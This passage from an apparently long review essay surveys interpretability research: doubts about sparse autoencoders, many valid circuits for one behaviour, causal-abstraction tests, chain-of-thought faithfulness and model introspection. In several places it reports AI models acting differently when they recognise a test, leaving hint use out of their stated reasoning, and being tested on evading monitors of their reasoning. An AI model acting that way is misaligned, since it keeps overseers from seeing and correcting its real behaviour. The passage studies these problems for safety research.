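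Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the random versions match the trained ones. No single random version comes close to the trained autoencoders on every measure, and the paper's main comparison uses the best random version for each measure. The fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on the other two tests.

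The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A random direction would reach only about 0.02. The team calculates that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given true feature, but a partial match may be enough to score well. When they tried a stricter limit of 0.95, the variation explained fell to 0.69, while the other two scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68. Even with that limit, a direction could reach a cosine of 0.31 with a true feature.

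The versions with random directions still learn when to activate each feature. The random encoder prevents most of this learning, and it did much worse on the description test, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. So the description test detects some of what training adds. The editing test sometimes detects almost none of it, as at a later layer of Gemma, where every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

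Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They didn't test transcoders, so their results don't refute the Dallas experiment. But the results do mean that a high score for a feature's description is weak evidence that the feature plays a part in the model's computation.

### Features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, changed the language model instead of the autoencoder. They replaced the weights of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Adebayo and colleagues had applied the same kind of test to saliency maps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues then trained ordinary autoencoders on the randomized models' activations.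 Descriptions of features from the random versions were about as accurate as those from the trained version in the largest model, but less accurate in the smallest.

A random transformer has learned nothing about Texas, but it still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers and passes a scrambled form of it from layer to layer. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds only to "Tuesday", which a language model can easily describe. This may be only part of the reason that features from random transformers can be described. Heap and colleagues also consider it possible that random networks add such structure themselves, and they leave the cause open. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random pattern for every occurrence of a word, and the descriptions were then hardly better than guesses.

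They also found that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random versions stayed tied to one or a few words in every layer. Researchers can use this difference to tell the trained and random models apart, which they cannot do with the usual average scores.

### Detecting harmful requests

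In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used for training. Autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the raw activations fitted to labelled examples. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that autoencoders at first looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but that simpler methods achieved similar results.

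This comparison is stronger evidence against autoencoders as detectors than as explanations. A probe is trained on labels for the task and can use all the information in the activations, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without those labels and loses some information when it compresses the activations. An autoencoder could therefore find real features and still perform worse than a probe. But the comparison does give reason to doubt that a "harmful request" feature would capture all of the model's information about harmful requests.

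Nanda makes a similar distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025. His team at Google DeepMind found autoencoders quite useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but worse than simple methods for detecting or changing a concept that the researcher can already name. Attribution graphs are also useful for suggesting explanations. Researchers used the Dallas graph to choose what to suppress and what to swap, and the evidence came from the results of those interventions.

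### Whether a complete account is possible

Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, also argued in the talk that interpretability researchers should stop aiming for a near-complete understanding of models. He prefers partial goals that can be tested on current systems. His main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. The researchers computed the difference between its activations on prompts about being in a test and its activations on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted this difference from the model's activations. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could repeat them without having to find a circuit.

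Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour comes from a vast number of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't trace single molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise study patterns across many neurons instead of individual circuits. They also point to a decade of methods, from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders, that caused excitement and then disappointment.

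Their opponents accept much of the premise but disagree about what follows from it. On Neuronpedia, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare AI models to living organisms, complex systems whose mechanisms nobody designed. Lindsey and colleagues call massive complexity the most consistent finding of their work on Haiku. Yet biologists have learned a great deal about organisms by studying cells and molecules. Potts (2025) sees this as a reason for optimism, arguing in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks should be easier to understand than organisms because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. The comparison supports studying mechanisms, but not the hope of a complete account, which biologists don't have for animals either.

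Researchers who still want full understanding have two main reasons. The first is that a model's behaviour may fit several explanations, such as that it is honest or that it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and only studying its internal workings may reveal which is right. The second is that nobody can predict when a safety method will stop working on a new kind of model without knowing why it works. These researchers also see measurable progress, especially in networks trained to have few connections. Critics reply that no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would mean ruling out that some other part of the model changes the answer, which is difficult because other parts sometimes take over when a researcher disables the one under study.

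### Does an explanation have to grow with the model?

Hendrycks and Hiscott's most general argument is about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can take in an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that behaves the same way.

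A network's size alone doesn't determine whether it has a simple explanation. If a network twice as wide had learned the same algorithm as Nanda's adding network, the formula describing it would not need to be any longer. A much smaller program could replace such a network, but this doesn't count against the explanation, because training may need a large network to find an algorithm that is short to write down.

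A complete explanation of a language model has to include every unrelated fact the model has memorised, such as people's birth dates. Larger models generally store more facts, so they generally need longer explanations. Anthropic's results fit this, though they cover only two models. The transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, used 88 of them per token on average and left an error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features and used 235 per token on average, but left an error of 21.7%.

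A complete account of this kind would be too long for anyone to read. Reading ten-word labels for a billion features at 238 words a minute, day and night, would take about 80 years, and the labels would leave out the connections between features. Potts acknowledges the worry that explanations become useless as systems grow, but mainly expresses confidence that researchers will find better approaches.

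An explanation of one mechanism does not have to get longer as a model stores more facts. "The model finds the state and then looks up its capital" would be just as long if the model stored facts about ten times as many cities. The argument from size therefore counts against a complete account of a large language model, but not against a true account of part of it.

A partial account can miss exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott stress that compression loses rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones, and the scrambled malware request is an example. This matters most to someone who wants to show that a model is safe. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their present method would very likely miss important ones, so finding nothing would be only modest evidence of safety. For example,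 if a method finds a hidden problem a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm, an auditor who thought the chance of a problem was 50% should lower it only to 43% after finding nothing.

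## Whether the evidence singles out one explanation

Researchers can reach conflicting explanations because they studied different networks that fit the same data (the Rashomon effect) or because they explained the same network in different ways.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained ten small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. A cue at the start of each prompt determined whether the transformer had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt or answer from a fixed table it had memorised. Seven of the ten learned both rules, with at least 99% accuracy on new prompts. In six of those seven, disabling the attention heads in three of the four layers damaged copying but not recall of the memorised answers, while disabling the MLPs in those layers damaged recall but not copying. The seventh failed this test. The explanation that attention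 heads do the copying and MLPs store the memorised answers therefore fits six of the networks but not the seventh, although all seven answer almost perfectly.

Several explanations of one network that all pass the same tests are harder to interpret than explanations of different networks, which can each be true of their own network. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can single out one set of parameter values. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations, which are identifiable if the accepted standards of evidence single out one of them.

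### Swapping internal values

One such standard comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly summarises a more complicated system. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it into a foundation for mechanistic interpretability in *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

A researcher starts by writing the proposed algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. For the lender's network, the variables could be a penalty for late payments, a penalty for debt, and a decision to refuse if the penalties add up to 2 or more.

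The researcher then needs a map that assigns each intermediate variable to a separate part of the network. Here the late-payment penalty goes to h₁ and the debt penalty to h₂.

The test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input but overwrites the part assigned to a variable with its value for another input. The same swap in the algorithm gives a prediction, which should match the network's output. Take the refused woman, whose activations are 2 and 1, and a man with no late payments who spends 60% of his income on debt. His activations are 0 and 3, so the lender refuses him too. If we put his h₁ into her run, the score is 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 and she gets the loan. The algorithm predicts this, because her debt alone is not enough for a refusal. If h₁ stored the final decision, the lender would still have refused her after the swap, since it had refused both applicants.

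Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. In the Dallas experiment, researchers made a less formal swap of this kind by replacing Haiku's "Texas" features with "California" ones.

Large networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, another method from Geiger and colleagues, therefore learns a rotation of the activations that makes swaps along the new directions have the predicted effects as often as possible. Because training fits the rotation to this test, researchers have to score it on swaps they didn't use for training.

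### Tens of thousands of explanations for six hidden units

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for an exhaustive search.

Many researchers first look for a circuit, then interpret its parts. The team tried every possible circuit, deleting the rest of the network each time, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and accepted every interpretation that was consistent with the activations. The perfect circuits had 45,543 acceptable interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

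An invented network shows how one unit can pass for two different gates. It has inputs a and b and three hidden units:

h₁ = a + b
h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)
h₃ = max(0, 1 − a − b)
output = 0.2 + 0.8h₁ − 1.8h₂ − 0.2h₃

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To read h₁ as a gate, we need a cut-off between "off" and "on". If the cut-off lies between 0 and 1, h₁ is an OR gate, and the output is 1 when h₁ is on and h₂ is off. If it lies between 1 and 2, h₁ is an AND gate, and the output is 1 when all three units are off. Both readings give the right output for every input.

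Here we can tell the OR and AND readings apart by swapping in a different value for h₁. If we run the network on 1 and 0 but set h₁ to 2, the output is 1.8, which is closer to 1 than to 0. The OR reading correctly predicts a 1, while the AND reading predicts a 0 because one unit is now on.

Swaps didn't single out one explanation for the real network. Some researchers propose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network, so Méloux and colleagues also tried this approach. They counted 56 formulas of limited depth for XOR, picked two, and searched for groups of units that could hold each formula's intermediate values. After excluding redundant maps, they found 159 with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including some for each of the two formulas.

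Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect maps from 8 to 3,700. The true number of circuit interpretations is higher, because the team skipped circuits that used most of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect map. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but going beyond four gates did not clearly reduce them further. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

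These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by one connection count as two explanations, as does the same algorithm found in two places. But it is still unclear which of the two XOR formulas the network uses, since both passed every swap.

### Maps that make any algorithm fit

The maps in the XOR study were simple, since they only divided the activations of a few units into ranges. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if maps can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak conditions any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, so the swap test cannot distinguish between algorithms. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must keep enough information to tell all inputs apart and must be able to produce every possible output. The network also needs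 enough parts to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

The map can act roughly as an enormous lookup table. The activations identify the input they came from, so the map can encode which two inputs a swap combines and what the algorithm would output. It then only has to supply activations that make the remaining layers produce that output, so the map itself would be carrying out the algorithm, regardless of what the network did.

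Sutter and colleagues also trained non-linear maps and scored them on held-out examples. In one task, a language model completes a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person mentioned first or second. Non-linear maps reached an accuracy of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. (The theorem assumes a network that can, so the problem is wider than the proof.)

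Linear maps, which include the rotations used in distributed alignment search, gave more sensible results. In a model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy improved roughly as the model's own performance did and was close to perfect only at the end of training, whereas a large non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start.

Not every algorithm fitted in practice. On a task about whether pairs of items are equal, one algorithm stayed at about 50% even with a non-linear map, which the team suspects was still too simple.

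### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for them repeatedly and compare the results. Two studies from 2026 did this and reached opposite conclusions.

Makou and colleagues studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. For example, after "A B C D … A B C", the correct next word was D. The team searched for circuits separately on words from each of four frequency ranges, from rare to common, and on a mixture. An automated method went through the connections between a model's components and removed each one that made little difference to the output. The team ran three searches for each kind of input in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

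The circuits looked different but seemed to do the same thing. In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency range shared only 39% of their connections on average, and circuits for different ranges shared 37%. Yet connections that the search found for only one range helped on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as they did on their own range. In all but the smallest of the five models, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five kinds of input performed almost as well as full circuits. The team also swapped activations between prompts with rare and common words, and in the same four models at least 94% of the swaps had the predicted effect.

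As a check, the team applied the search to the six small transformers that copied with attention and remembered with their MLPs. In these models, parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. Still, "the same" slightly overstates the result for the largest Pythia model, where circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones.

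Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. Mahale varied the search method as well as the prompts, trying 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. Just under half of them produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement that a company might file under the EU's AI Act, saying which layers were responsible and whether few or many components were involved. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the next most common (28%) to a few components in late layers.

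Mahale argues that these circuits are not interchangeable:

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Connections that two circuits share | 37% to 80% on average, depending on the model | 4% for the median pair |
| Examples on which both are right or both wrong | 78% to 93%, except in the smallest model | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | about 0 for the same frequency range, 0.15 to 0.27 for different ranges | 0.015 |

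Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If p is the observed agreement and q is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − q)/(1 − q). A kappa near zero means knowing which examples one circuit gets wrong doesn't help predict the other's mistakes.

A kappa near zero is weak evidence of different mechanisms. Suppose two circuits carry out the same algorithm and each gets a random 10% of examples wrong. They agree on 82% of examples (0.9² + 0.1²), the rate expected by chance, so kappa is zero. The Pythia circuits for the same frequency range also had a kappa of about zero, even though they worked equally well on each other's data. Kappa would also be near zero if the two circuits had been scored on different prompts, and Mahale's random seeds determine which prompts are used.

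The circuits also differed greatly in quality. Makou and colleagues' circuits kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, again except in the smallest model. Mahale's circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and a third of them had only 10. Their average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on size. A circuit that picks the right one of two names only half the time may not be carrying out any mechanism for the task, let alone the same one as a good circuit.

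Finally, Mahale varied the measure used to choose circuits. Some measures favor circuits that work well alone, while others favor circuits that the network can't do without. If two parts of a network can each do the job, either part works alone, but removing one does no harm. Circuits chosen by different measures may therefore differ even when both analyses are correct. This explains only some of the variation, because the statements still differed 59% of the time even among circuits chosen by the same measure.

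The two studies are therefore less contradictory than they look. Makou and colleagues give good reason to think that different circuits can reflect one mechanism, at least when the search method is fixed and the circuits work well. Mahale shows that claims about the mechanism's location depend heavily on the analyst. When Mahale left circuit size out of the claims and compared only circuits of equal size, the layers named still differed 27% of the time. The figure for random circuits of the same sizes was 38%, so the search found something, but not enough to settle which layers were responsible. Applying Makou and colleagues' swap and transfer tests to Mahale's most accurate circuits would show whether those circuits share a mechanism.

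### Every subset of twelve neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined a simpler kind of evidence, the effect of removing neurons from a model. The company Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from a language model, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. To find out how many neurons such a demonstration needs and whether other neurons would work too, Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

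One group of neurons seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero made almost no difference. But replacing the group's values with those from questions about other countries also made almost no difference. The values were nearly the same for every question, so as far as these tests show, the model depended on these neurons but didn't store information about particular capitals in them.

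Yavuz then used two-step questions, such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. He copied the values of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone, whose answer is Simba. This made the model prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while copying random neurons never did. Values from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is general disruption. Often a few of the 12 neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two non-overlapping subsets could each change the answer.

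Those 17 cases don't show that there are two rival mechanisms, because the effects of the neurons roughly added together. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.5 points and each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by one. Any four neurons are then enough to change the answer. That single rule describes all 495 minimal groups, even though many pairs of them share no neurons. If the lead were 6.5 points, it would take seven neurons, and any two groups of seven would overlap. This fits Yavuz's finding that separate subsets were much more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although he chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

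### Choosing among explanations that pass

One reply to the problem, suggested by the twelve neurons, is to treat equivalent explanations as one. Makou and colleagues do this when they regard their circuits as samples from a class of interchangeable circuits. This is a good reply where tests have shown that the differences don't matter, but it can't settle what a unit computes if one explanation treats it as an OR gate and another as an AND gate.

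Another reply is to restrict the maps. Researchers can decide how complex a map may be before they see the results, and fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights as a control. That control would have exposed the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models. Allowing only linear maps is riskier, because networks may store some information non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they do. Restrictions also wouldn't have helped with the XOR network, whose maps were already simple.

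Preferring the shortest explanation would rule out lookup tables if the length of the map counted too. But there is no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, and many explanations can be equally short, like the 495 groups of four neurons. Méloux and colleagues doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more unit than an entirely different one. The shortest algorithm may also be the wrong one, as it would be for the network that adds on a circle.

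The least demanding reply is to require only that an explanation predict the effects of interventions. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms, because both make the same predictions. This seems the best standard for someone who wants to control a network, provided the explanation is tested on interventions that weren't used to choose it. Explanations that have passed the same tests may still predict different results for a new one, as the two readings of h₁ did, so researchers should look for interventions where the predictions differ. The revised explanations of the permutation networks came partly from tests that had not been applied to the earlier ones.

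A regulator can't run those experiments for every filing. Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses lead to it. None of his statements reached 80%, the loosest threshold he considered. The closest, at 73%, was a statement with only two possible versions. The rule would stop a company from choosing the analysis that suits it, but it wouldn't guarantee that the statement is true, because several consultants could fit surrogates to the same records and all conclude that the lender refuses applicants under 30.

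## Explanations that a language model gives of itself

A researcher who can't decide between several accounts of a language model might ask the model how it got its answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this description leaves out the lookup-table features that the attribution graph had shown.

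The mismatch isn't surprising, because the text a model learns from contains many explanations of how to add but little or nothing about the model's own features. A model produces a description of itself in the same way as any other text, so the description needs checking as much as a surrogate or a saliency map does.

Haiku gave its account after it had answered, so the account can't have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought, which is reasoning that a model writes before its answer, can help because the model predicts each token from all the text so far, including its own. If it has written that the long side of a triangle is 13 cm, it can use that 13 when it adds up the perimeter, but it may get the perimeter some other way.

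Many researchers don't check whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. Barez and colleagues had a language model sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and it classed 21.7% of them as relying on these explanations as true accounts of a model's computation or as a safety measure. Barez and colleagues expect a faithful chain of thought to give the factors that decided the answer and how those factors led to it, but not to mention every internal calculation.

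### The hint test

Researchers usually test a model's explanations by adding a known factor to the prompt. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. In the cases where the model switches to that option, they count how often its reasoning includes the hint as a reason for the answer.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7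 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, some of them released as late as early 2026. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size had almost nothing to do with them. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

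| Hint | Switched answers | Reasoning credits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got the answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on how one measures them. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Chen's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge, another language model, was more lenient. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the judge gave a rate of 53.9%, but a classifier that started with a keyword search gave 97.3%. The judge counted a case only if the reasoning depended on the hint, and a chain of thought can mention the professor while presenting the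 answer as the model's own conclusion.

A model's reasoning can omit the hint and still be faithful. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 30 questions, but would have switched on six of them if asked again without the hint. Perfectly faithful reasoning would then credit the hint for only 80% of the switches. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites another possibility, that the model had a limited computation budget and its written reasoning is merely incomplete.

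Examining a model's internal workings can settle whether a particular explanation is true. Anthropic's researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8, which led to 4. Their analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from the hint and worked backwards to the 0.8. This is much better evidence that an explanation is false than the model's failure to mention a hint, but it takes far more work to obtain.

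People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword search, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young believes that the models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but that seems too strong, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

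### When the model needs its written steps

A model could answer many questions in the hint test without writing anything first. Defenders of chain of thought argue that harder tasks are different. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many consecutive steps it can carry out before producing the next token, so in a longer calculation some intermediate results have to pass through the written text. *Think Fast* (2026) found that without written reasoning, the best models it tested could reliably track data over up to five or six linked steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, one by Emmons and colleagues and one by Sydney Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

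*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tests whether the steps a model writes affect its answer. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm and answers 30. The researcher changes the 13 to 16, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the answer is now 33, the model used the written number. If it is still 30, the model either noticed the error or didn't need the step.

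Jia and Mu did this with questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, had originally answered correctly:

| Tasks | Model's usual accuracy | Corrupted step leads to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge in 29 subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The three rows aren't strictly comparable, because the team changed numbers in the mathematics problems and inserted false statements in the others. But when they changed numbers in multi-step arithmetic from the hardest set, 64.5% of the continuations went wrong, compared with 3.9% for school mathematics.

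This supports the defenders on an important point, since the model clearly relied on its written numbers when the arithmetic was hard. The false statements are weaker evidence, because an uncertain model may follow a confident assertion even if it never needed the original step, much as it follows the professor. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer wrong answers on the same test. Jia and Mu attribute this to self-checking, so a model with a low rate of wrong answers may still rely on its written steps.

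They also stress that they measured whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the computation behind it. Barez and colleagues mention models that write a wrong value, such as 16 for the third side of a triangle, and later use the correct 13 without comment. Conversely, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that models can produce surplus text, writing long after they have settled on an answer.

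Even if a model's written reasoning has to contain the information needed for a hard task, it doesn't have to reveal everything an overseer wants to know. Monitorability is the extent to which someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows more about what Astra can do than about what it normally does.

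### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that hint tests work only on models that are swayed by hints, and they think such models are increasingly uncommon. Young's models, however, still switched to the hinted option in 20% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues propose measuring how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

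They gave a model a description of, say, a patient, and asked whether the patient had heart disease and why. They then chose a second patient from the same data who differed in at most two respects. Other language models predicted the first model's answer for the second patient, once without its explanation and once with it. If a₀ and a₁ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the score is

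(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

An improvement in accuracy from 80% to 86% scores 30% because it removes 30% of the errors. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained useful information. But for between 5% and 15% of the explanations, all five predictors were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the sexes were swapped, it violated that principle by swerving into the men.

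To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

The comparison is too easy to support that conclusion, because the other model hadn't studied the first one and was explaining its own answer, which happened to be the same. An outsider who had seen a few hundred of the first model's decisions might have explained them better than the first model did.

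### Reports on internal states

Philosophers say that you have privileged access to your own hunger because you feel it, while other people have to infer it from your face or from what you tell them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a case in which a language model did not need privileged access to report on itself. After writing a sentence, the model could identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. A second model that read the same prompt and sentence did just as well, because the randomness is visible in the text.

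To rule out such clues, researchers change the model's activations without changing the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey does this with concept injection. He finds the pattern of activations for a concept, adds it to the model's activations during a conversation, and asks whether the model notices anything unusual. When he added the pattern for text in capital letters, one reply included the phrase "overly intense, high-volume concept". The model gave such replies in only some trials, and Lindsey warns that nothing like an injection happens in normal use.

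The result also depends on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept while a model processed earlier text, removed it, and then asked the model about it. The probability that the model answered "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability after an injection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model had evidently kept some trace of the injection that didn't show in its ordinary answers.

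Researchers disagree about how much a correct "yes" shows. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists four criteria for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, it must change when the internal state changes, the state must not influence it through the model's own earlier output, and the model must represent the state as its own instead of merely putting it into words. Concept injection works well for establishing the second and third criteria, but the fourth is much harder to establish. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), four open-weight models often mistook another kind of manipulation for an injection, even when instructed to tell them apart. The models may have detected something odd without detecting that it was inside them.

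Training a model to report its internal states can make the problem worse. Suppose the lender adds an output to its network and trains it on past applicants to report the activation h₁. The new output could learn to read h₁, or it could calculate the same number from the applicant's late payments. Both would be accurate on every application, but only the first would change if someone overwrote h₁. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found this kind of bypass in language models that had learned to report internal signals from examples. Intervening on the signals during training reduced it.

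### Translating activations into text

Another approach is to train a separate language model to read the activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues ask such a model questions in ordinary words and add activations from the model under study at placeholder tokens in the prompt. They train it on questions with known answers, such as which words came just before or after the activations, or what instructions the model under study had received. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) extends the idea to activations from a different model than the one that reads them. It first trains an adapter to align the activations with text, then trains the system to answer questions.

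An oracle that correctly answers questions about the original text may only have reconstructed the text from the activations. Its answers would then provide no more information about the model's computation than the text does. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also test their oracles on information that isn't in the text, such as facts the model learned in further training. This is a better test because the researchers know the correct answers, which can't be found by reading the text.

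*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) takes the correct answers for training from existing explanation methods. For example, the explainer learns to describe what activates a given direction in a model by training on descriptions from another procedure. It can be much faster than that procedure, but it will also learn the procedure's mistakes. Anthropic's researchers mislabelled the feature for "6 plus 9", and an explainer trained on their label would have repeated the error.

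Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, do without correct answers. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes them, one language model turns an activation h into a text, and another turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

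where h̄ is the average activation. The texts are readable, but they contain false claims about what the model had been reading, and the rate of such claims doesn't fall with training. This may be because the reward never checks whether a sentence is true. If a text correctly conveys that the model was reading a refusal letter from a bank and adds a wrong date, the second model can ignore the date and still rebuild the activation well.

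### Comparing the account with an outside observer's

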